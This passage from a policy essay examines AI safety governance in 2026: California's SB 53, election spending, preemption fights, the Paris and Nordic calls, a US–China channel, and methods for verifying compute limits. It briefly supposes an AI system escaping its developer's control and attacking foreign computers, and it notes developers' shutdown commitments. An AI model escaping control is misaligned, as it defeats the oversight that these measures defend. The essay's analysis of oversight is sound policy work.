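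The Senate passed an early version 37–0 in May 2025, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Opposition grew once the bill included duties for developers, and the Senate approved the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January and Newsom's signature to 29 September. Nine months is fast, but the campaign had already spent most of 2024 on an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

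The law's duties for companies are close to what most of the leading developers had already promised in Seoul, and according to its findings, the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily. The advocates gained legal obligations and employee protections that the Seoul commitments lacked. A large developer now has to follow its framework as well as publish one. It breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Employees who work on severe risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation.

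Advocates' contribution to SB 53 is also much easier to see than their contribution to Bletchley. The committee names the bill's sponsors, whereas PauseAI can only point out that a summit followed its protest. The sponsors still depended on Wiener, on a governor who wanted some kind of bill after his veto, and on a frontier developer willing to support the bill.

### Election spending

Passing the next law will probably cost more. The month before Newsom signed SB 53, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light federal regulation. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic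 gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, though election records show a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

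The number of winners doesn't tell us much about what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and at least 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Wiener, who will take his experience with SB 53 to the House of Representatives. Voters had also turned against AI for reasons that neither network created, above all data centres and jobs. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so some of these candidates would have won without the networks' money.

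Defeating Bores may have hurt the industry side more than it helped. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the only Democratic donor the fund had named said he would not give again.

Few advocacy groups could pay such sums, and US law bars charities from supporting candidates. The $15 million that Public First spent unsuccessfully on Bores could have paid a hundred policy staff $150,000 each for a year. Depending on money from a frontier developer and its chief executive is also risky for the movement. Anthropic wants more regulation than its rivals do, but it sells the same kind of product. A network that relies on Anthropic's founders may find it hard to support a rule that would stop the company from releasing a model.

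### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes an early December debate in Washington about preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when the article was written. Preemption is the main threat to what advocates have won in California and New York, because a weak federal statute could replace both states' laws at once.

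In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has since tried to limit state AI laws in other ways. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore invalid. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that only Congress can override a state law, and by late November the courts had not settled the question.

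Pressure can weaken or block state laws without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with extra protection for children. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

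In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size and include risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The audits would go beyond SB 53. But the bill would also bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the three areas that matter most here.

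An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed the bargaining. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members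 from both parties have started a caucus on AI safety.

A federal law is still far from certain. Democrats will have 56 senators, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House. Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, which also protects state laws from preemption. The full text of Trahan's new version had not come out by the end of November, so an American group with contacts in Congress has a chance to influence binding language while the Swiss hosts are choosing their topics.

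The industry's case for a single national standard has some merit. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that conflicting state rules fall hardest on smaller companies. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument about small companies is weak for frontier laws, since the main duties in SB 53 begin at $500 million in revenue and no small company trains frontier models.

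### What these laws don't do

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build it. The California committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards. The law requires a company to explain how it handles catastrophic risk but has few rules for judging whether its approach is good enough.

SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its own framework either, as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, and it allowed the change on those terms. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban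 and brought the law closer to California's.

Some groups now want stronger laws. Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, a power no American law gives it yet.

It is too early to know whether the disclosure changes what companies do. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one covering reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymous, so they will be less useful for pressuring a particular company, but they will be the first official evidence of whether anyone files reports.

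### The objection about China

Laws in California or Washington do not bind developers in Beijing or Hangzhou, and opponents of regulation often cite this. The executive order against state AI laws said that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies could win only if they were free to innovate. Even supporters of regulation feel they have to answer this argument. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he promised that it would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI".

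The objection is strong against a cap on development but much weaker against existing laws. Writing a framework and reporting incidents, as those laws require, takes a few dozen people at most in a company that spends billions on computing power, so it will hardly decide who leads. Congress can also hold back Chinese developers by restricting the chips they can buy. The House leaders of both parties support adding such restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. A legislator who trusts export controls to preserve the American lead has less reason to fear an audit requirement. But tighter controls may convince Beijing that Washington only wants to win, and make a shared text harder to negotiate.

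An international text could weaken the objection if it committed China to the same duty. A senator who proposed mandatory testing of whether AI models help people make biological weapons could then say that Chinese developers faced the same requirement. This would persuade other senators only if the text named a specific duty and they believed China was carrying it out. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but the declaration contains no such duty. Chinese companies' promises, similar to those made in Seoul, would help the senator somewhat more, because an opponent couldn't claim that only Americans are doing this work.

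There is very little sign that legislators have used summit texts this way. The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the governor's expert group, legislative hearings and industry practice, but no summit. Obernolte and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin gave domestic reasons for the FRONTIER Act. The nearest example is the group of British parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but they were criticising a company and had no bill to pass. A search of committee hearings in Washington, Brussels and London might find more. It is plausible that a better declaration would help pass national laws, but so far there is almost no evidence for it.

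Technical standards look like a better route from international work into law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. California's Department of Technology must also consider thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. Under the EU AI Act, officials must take international approaches into account in codes of practice. If governments had finished the risk thresholds they planned in Seoul, officials in both places would have had something more specific to draw on than a general statement about trustworthy AI.

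### The White House accord

National politics can also produce texts as weak as a summit declaration. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*).

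The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes the external audits that Wiener had to give up. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common method of testing (Kumari, *US AI accord*). None of the four commitments, quoted at length in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has a deadline or requires a company to publish its auditors' findings, so outsiders will find it hard to grade the companies as they did after Seoul. The six companies are also all American, unlike the Seoul signatories.

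The accord may reassure people in the way critics fear summit declarations do. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology. It came as calls for regulation were growing, and a member of Congress who dislikes the FRONTIER Act can now argue that companies have already agreed to audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as a turn back towards light regulation after Trump's order in June for a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before their release.

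Advocates can still use the accord, which says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anyone who introduces an audit requirement in the new Congress can quote that sentence and point out that Trump and six technology leaders signed the accord.

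## Could a smaller group of countries achieve more?

Governments that find summit declarations too weak can form a smaller coalition, which agrees on more than a universal forum would accept and lets other countries join later. Governments formed several in 2026. In September, Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier AI, and the United States and China agreed to hold their own dialogue. In November, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

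### Breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is the number of countries in it, and its depth is how much it changes what they would otherwise have done. The New Delhi declaration is broad but has almost no depth. If every member has to consent, an agreement can be only as deep as the most reluctant member will accept.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order in which countries join can ease this trade-off. Suppose four of ten countries want to require tests before a powerful AI model is released, and the other six would accept only a duty to share information. If all ten write the rules together by majority vote, they will settle for sharing information. If the four start alone, they can require the tests and admit other countries as each becomes willing to accept them. A country that joins on those terms has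 little reason to vote the tests away, so the group may eventually include all ten and still require the tests.

Starting with a small group works only if other countries have a reason to join later and the founders have time to wait. The European Union took more than half a century to grow from six members to 28, and access to its market was a large part of the attraction. AI safety gives outsiders less reason to join. If a few countries stop the release of a model that would help terrorists make a pathogen, every other country becomes safer too, without contributing anything. A coalition would also have to grow much faster than the EU did, because developers release new frontier models every few months.

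The economist William Nordhaus studied this kind of free-riding in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He modelled climate agreements among fifteen regions of the world and found that, without penalties, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. When members charged a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members, a rate of a few per cent was enough to hold a large coalition together at a moderate carbon price, but higher carbon prices needed larger tariffs.

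An AI club could use access to its market as the penalty. Consider an imaginary developer that makes $10 billion in profit a year (all the numbers in this example are invented). Some of that profit comes from the club's members, and the developer loses it if they shut the company out. It does better by complying when:

probability of exclusion × profit lost > cost of complying

Suppose independent tests and audits cost the developer $0.4 billion a year, and delaying every release worldwide by six months costs $3 billion.

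| Club's share of the developer's profit | Profit lost if excluded | Will it accept audits ($0.4 billion)? | Will it accept the delay ($3 billion)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.4 billion | No; it only breaks even if exclusion is certain | No |
| 20% | $2 billion | Yes, if exclusion is more than 20% likely | No |
| 40% | $4 billion | Yes, if exclusion is more than 10% likely | Yes, if exclusion is more than 75% likely |

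A club of countries that supplies a fifth of a developer's profit can therefore get the developer to accept audits, even if the developer expects the club to back down most of the time, but it cannot get the delay, however determined it is.

Shutting out an AI developer would also hurt the club's members more than Nordhaus's tariff would. The tariff brings in revenue, whereas exclusion brings in none and deprives the members' own hospitals and businesses of a product they were using. Developers know this, so they may not believe the threat.

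### The Paris Call

None of the coalitions formed in 2026 uses a penalty. The Paris Call came out of a meeting of around 50 participants, many on video, that President Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI. Global Issues reported that the Call had the support of 17 states and ten developers by 20 November.

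The wording also varies slightly between copies. The French and Dutch governments' versions include "verification" among the areas where signatories urgently want results, but the Canadian version does not.

The signatories made firm promises on some points and hedged on others.

| Who | Firmer promises | Hedged promises |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; install ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; work on a clear governance structure |
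| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Both | Publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them | Explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help |

The shutdown promise is the most useful of these because it covers models that a company is still training or has not released. An advocate can ask OpenAI or Anthropic what its mechanism is and who has the authority to use it. The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, because developers will support it "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could change nothing and still claim to comply. Signatories also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little where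 no such standards exist. Developers acknowledge that users can strip the safeguards out of open models, but they don't promise to do anything about it.

The Call has no deadlines, no sanctions and no agreed level of risk at which a developer must stop. It doesn't set a date for another meeting or give anyone the job of checking progress.

The text names "model misalignment" and "loss of control", while the New Delhi declaration avoided the word "risk". Macron got plainer language about severe dangers by inviting fewer states, but not stronger duties than companies had accepted in Seoul.

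According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the French presidency considered the declaration the first to bring together company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That is hard to reconcile with the commitments sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024, which the Call itself credits with preparing the ground. It would be fairer to say that chief executives and heads of government signed one text with duties for both. Macron also wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

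The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, objected that the Call is too weak. CeSIA had helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do. The Paris signatories set no such limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, similarly told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that he had no objection to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

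The first civil society signatories were Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, the safety group SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and the French think tank Ifri. CeSIA was not among them, though it could still have signed later because the Call remained open. French safety groups were thus split at the launch. SaferAI's endorsement may help it be heard by the French government on how the evaluation framework should work, while CeSIA is freer to criticise the result.

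CeSIA is right about enforcement, but the Seoul commitments had no enforcement mechanism either, and they seem to have worked in part because they specified a product and a date. The Paris Call specifies a product, the repository of test findings, but no date. The advocates who signed it could ask the French government to set one. That is a far smaller request than sanctions, and it might achieve a good deal.

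### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their initiative on 21 September, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN. Its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), proposes that companies accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also proposes that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

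The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, and that the leaders had not specified the thresholds at which states would meet. The leaders also set no deadlines or penalties.

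Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the United States and the Soviet Union both helped found that agency in 1957, and the United States is openly hostile to Støre's proposal. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

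The call has already had some effect at the UN. Guterres welcomed it and repeated its idea of an institution. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Lulu Ranne, Finland's transport and communications minister, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call. Her government had launched the call, so she had an interest in saying this, but Guterres did ask for talks on a framework at the summit. That came within two months of the call, which is quick for the UN, though the only result so far is a request for talks.

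Norway will also chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 and intends to make frontier AI safety its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). This group could be a sensible place to start under the Downs, Rocke and Barsoom model. Leaders of six of the eight countries, all but Sweden and Lithuania, were among the first to sign the call. A group that small could agree within a year on what counts as a serious incident. Its market would be too small for it to impose much on OpenAI or Google, but a larger group could adopt its definition.

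For advocates, the most useful word in the call is "mandatory". Companies cannot make testing mandatory for themselves, but the leaders who signed could introduce bills at home to require it. For example, a group in Nairobi can ask President William Ruto when Kenya will require the tests he called for.

Signing is much easier than legislating. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was taking a leading role in the international effort, he pointed to domestic measures, including proposed chatbot rules, and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI. Both may be worthwhile, but neither requires a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it.

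### Technical work without a declaration

The government institutes that test AI cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 under an earlier name that included the word "safety". Its founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

The institutes compare methods and test the same systems together. In 2025, several of them jointly tested AI agents to learn how much differences in their set-ups changed the results. Without this work, one institute could rate a model as dangerous and another as safe only because they had allowed it a different number of attempts. The work needs staff and computing power, but it can start without ministers approving a statement about catastrophic risk.

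Pairs of countries can go further. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They plan to make their security standards compatible and regularly share what they learn about frontier models' capabilities, and they may also coordinate evaluations and exchange staff. They will also use the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, to share sensitive reports that a country would be unlikely to give to 88 others.

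The network can only supply regulators with methods; it can't compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. But regulators in Brussels and Sacramento already have to consider international standards or approaches. If the institutes agreed on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, officials in both places could use the test without waiting for a summit. This makes the network a good investment for groups with technical staff, though campaigning groups have much less to offer it.

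The Paris signatories gave the institutes more to do by recognising their role in making test results comparable. The network might well have done that anyway, but the Call could help an institute ask its ministry for money.

### The United States and China

The US-China dialogue is the smallest group that includes both main competitors. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. But it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

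A channel could still be valuable in an emergency. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Similar channels have a mixed record, though. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials are more likely to answer if both governments have agreed in advance which incidents to report.

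After Trump went to China again in November for the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the 2024 agreement in writing, but no written statement released after the talks mentions the new one, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Bessent's account is therefore weak evidence of a commitment. Even if both leaders accept the principle, they have not defined involvement, which could mean as little as an officer approving a machine's recommendation in three seconds.

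Neither government has announced a commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said "we have to be careful" with the technology but opposed any regulation that would "control or stifle" it. A slowdown would be difficult even if both governments were willing, because each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down too.

The dialogue includes the countries missing from the Paris and Nordic initiatives, but they want much less. It is also the hardest coalition for an outside group to influence, because it has no open list of signatories and its officials meet in private. Researchers with contacts in both countries could still propose a short list of incidents that each government should report, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks foreign computers.

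### Making market access conditional

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate commentary by the policy analyst Gordon LaForge and the former UN official Robert C. Orr, who propose a way for other countries to gain some influence over developers. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit only AI companies that accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. These countries would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities, monitor incidents together and agree on red lines for frontier AI in time for the Geneva summit.

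This is close to Nordhaus's club, but with companies in place of countries. The countries LaForge and Orr name produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output, so few developers could ignore them if they acted together.

The main objection is that these countries host few frontier developers and could lose access to the best models. A company might withdraw, or release its products months later than elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new AI models that could process images, citing uncertain rules. If a Brazilian bank has to use last year's model while its American competitors use this year's, the bank and its customers will complain to their government.

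Two earlier cases suggest that companies often prefer to comply when a demand is easy to meet. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, and DeepSeek changed its privacy policy to have downloads restored. Each country acted alone, with a much smaller market than the proposed club would have. But a privacy notice costs almost nothing, while audits of a frontier model would cost more and might reveal something that delays a release.

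Competition among developers also weakens the objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised in Paris to support independent evaluation, with the hedges noted above. If they accepted audits and Google refused, Google could lose its customers in the club to a rival. The club would face a serious problem only if all the leading companies refused together.

They might do so if Washington encouraged them, and the American government is probably a greater danger to the plan than any company. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American companies. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, because he had broken off trade talks over it. A government that gave up an enacted tax under that pressure may not defend an audit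 requirement for long. Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence.

The club's members could try to threaten Washington in return, but their role in the chip supply chain is more useful for discouraging American retaliation. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI systems need. But ASML relies on American components, and no Dutch government is likely to cut off its largest ally's chip supply over the frequency of audits.

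Conditions on sales also fail to address some dangers. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally without selling it to anyone. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, people in the club can download it whether or not regulators have approved the company's products. The club could address internal use by copying another feature of Nordhaus's design, a tariff on everything an outsider exports. It would then admit a company's ordinary products only if the company also accepted audits of its internal models. This would greatly increase the penalty for refusing audits, and it would raise many questions under trade law.

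The EU is the obvious place to start because its AI Act already requires testing. Japan or Brazil could begin by accepting the same evaluations, so that a company would need only one audit for several markets. This would lower the cost of complying and spread the risk of American retaliation. But the EU has not committed to such a club. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, noted that the participant list for Macron's meeting included no official EU representatives, although the Commission's president had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. Only one of the non-EU countries that LaForge and Orr name, South Africa, was among that call's first signatories.

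A club that required testing and audits could probably survive losing one or two developers, and it might not lose any. If it tried to impose a long delay, it would probably fail, because the delay would cost companies too much and give the US government a stronger reason to intervene.

### Do these coalitions replace the summits?

Some of this cooperation did begin at the summits. When Canada and Britain first announced that their safety institutes would work together, they described the plan as building on the Bletchley Declaration (Government of Canada, *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*). Ministers from Canada and Norway met on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and issued a joint statement on AI the following month (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). Both countries later signed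 the Norwegian and Finnish call and the Paris Call.

But these governments would very likely have come together without the New Delhi summit, because they are close allies whose ministers meet in many other places. Macron's meeting in November followed up on contacts between leaders and AI companies at the June G7 summit in Évian. Solomon convened a group of like-minded ministers on 18 September, three days before the Norwegian and Finnish call. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns that AI companies had raised.

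The summits' more lasting contribution may be their specific promises. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies' commitments from Seoul among the work its signatories are building on. It leaves out the declarations from New Delhi and from Paris in 2025, even though Macron hosted the 2025 summit.

There is also some evidence that smaller groups are replacing the broad summits as the place to address safety. Macron dropped severe risk from the statement at the global summit he hosted in Paris in 2025, then got it back in at a 2026 meeting of about 50 people. A government that wants to be precise about loss of control now has better places to do so than a meeting that needs approval from India, China and the United States. If this continues, the broad summits may keep focusing mainly on trade and access to AI while the coalitions deal with safety.

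The coalitions could still use the Geneva summit. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common agenda, and June 2027 would be a natural date for the Paris signatories to open their repository or for the Nordic and Baltic countries to publish a shared definition of an incident. Countries that finish such work beforehand don't need the host's draft to mention it. Britain will also chair the G20 in 2027 and has promised to make AI central to its presidency. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, both belong to the G20, so a coalition will have a second chance that year to show them its work.

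## Does work on verification have to come first?

The United States and China are unlikely to accept a binding limit on AI in any forum unless each can check that the other is keeping to it. Some safety advocates think work on verification, the technical and institutional methods for checking this, should come before other international work. They argue that a government that slows its own companies while a rival secretly carries on will fall behind without becoming much safer, so both governments may turn down a deal that both would prefer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare this to the prisoner's dilemma in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and add that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

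Better verification tools would be useful in any later negotiation, whoever hosted it. Working on them also looks safer for an advocate than endorsing a weak declaration, because a minister would struggle to present a tool such as a power meter as approval of a national race.

### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^27 operations to train one model, ten times the threshold in California's law. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the time it takes to reach the limit is:

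seconds = 10^27 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A developer with 300,000 chips would need about three months, and one with 30,000 would need more than two and a half years. Newer chips are faster, but inspectors could still ignore laptops and university clusters.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies rules at roughly this scale, with thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers declare their work accurately, that the declared work obeys the rule, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the easiest of these checks to evade, so strong checks on three would do little to stop it if the fourth were weak.

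| What inspectors need | Leading method | Maturity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Chip registry and remote location checks | Early products for location; no international registry | Chips already sold; chips made in China |
| What the chips are running | Rerunning samples of declared work; recording network traffic and power use | Laboratory tests and pilots on single racks | Whole data centres; determined cheating |
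| Undeclared sites | Satellites, intelligence, sales records, whistleblowers | Long used in arms control | Many small sites linked together |
| Protection of secrets | Secure chip features; a neutral data centre | Small pilots; no neutral data centre | Hacking by states |

### Locating the chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, keeping a registry of owners and auditing chips at random. A registry is feasible because many of the steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

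A server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a request that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia has built optional software that uses reply times in this way.

A registry would need to cover the millions of chips that companies have already bought, and China would have to register the ones it makes itself. Beijing may also see location checks as hostile. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Longview's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers money for location checks and says they could help enforce American export controls. Longview, a philanthropic funder, also hopes such mechanisms could one day verify a treaty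 with China, but it will be harder to persuade Beijing that a tool is neutral if Washington first uses it against Chinese buyers.

### Finding out what the chips are running

A developer can show how it trained a model by saving copies of it at intervals and handing over a cryptographic commitment to each copy, a short string that fixes the contents without revealing them. Inspectors then pick a few intervals at random and rerun the training for those intervals on computers they trust. If the result matches the next saved copy within a small margin, the developer did that part of the training as declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this approach as still needing research and development.

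The same paper gives the same rating to a more direct way of enforcing a limit on operations, which is to seal a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The second processor would count operations and destroy its secret keys if anyone opened the case.

Rerunning declared work can't show that the chips did nothing else. Computing takes electricity, so inspectors could also check power use, but this is a weak check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate the most hidden computing that a record of power use cannot rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the record ruled out almost nothing. A developer who deliberately matched the energy use of honest work could hide at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions, with inspectors able to rerun the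 declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

These percentages make a large difference to the hypothetical limit. If they applied to a data centre with 300,000 H100s, hiding 41% would equal having 123,000 secret chips, enough to reach 10^27 operations in about eight months. At 5.9%, it would take about four and a half years, and by then the resulting model would probably be far behind the frontier.

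Inspectors can also check network traffic, because chips training a large model together have to exchange a lot of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record all traffic in and out of a cluster in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and does not cover undeclared computers.

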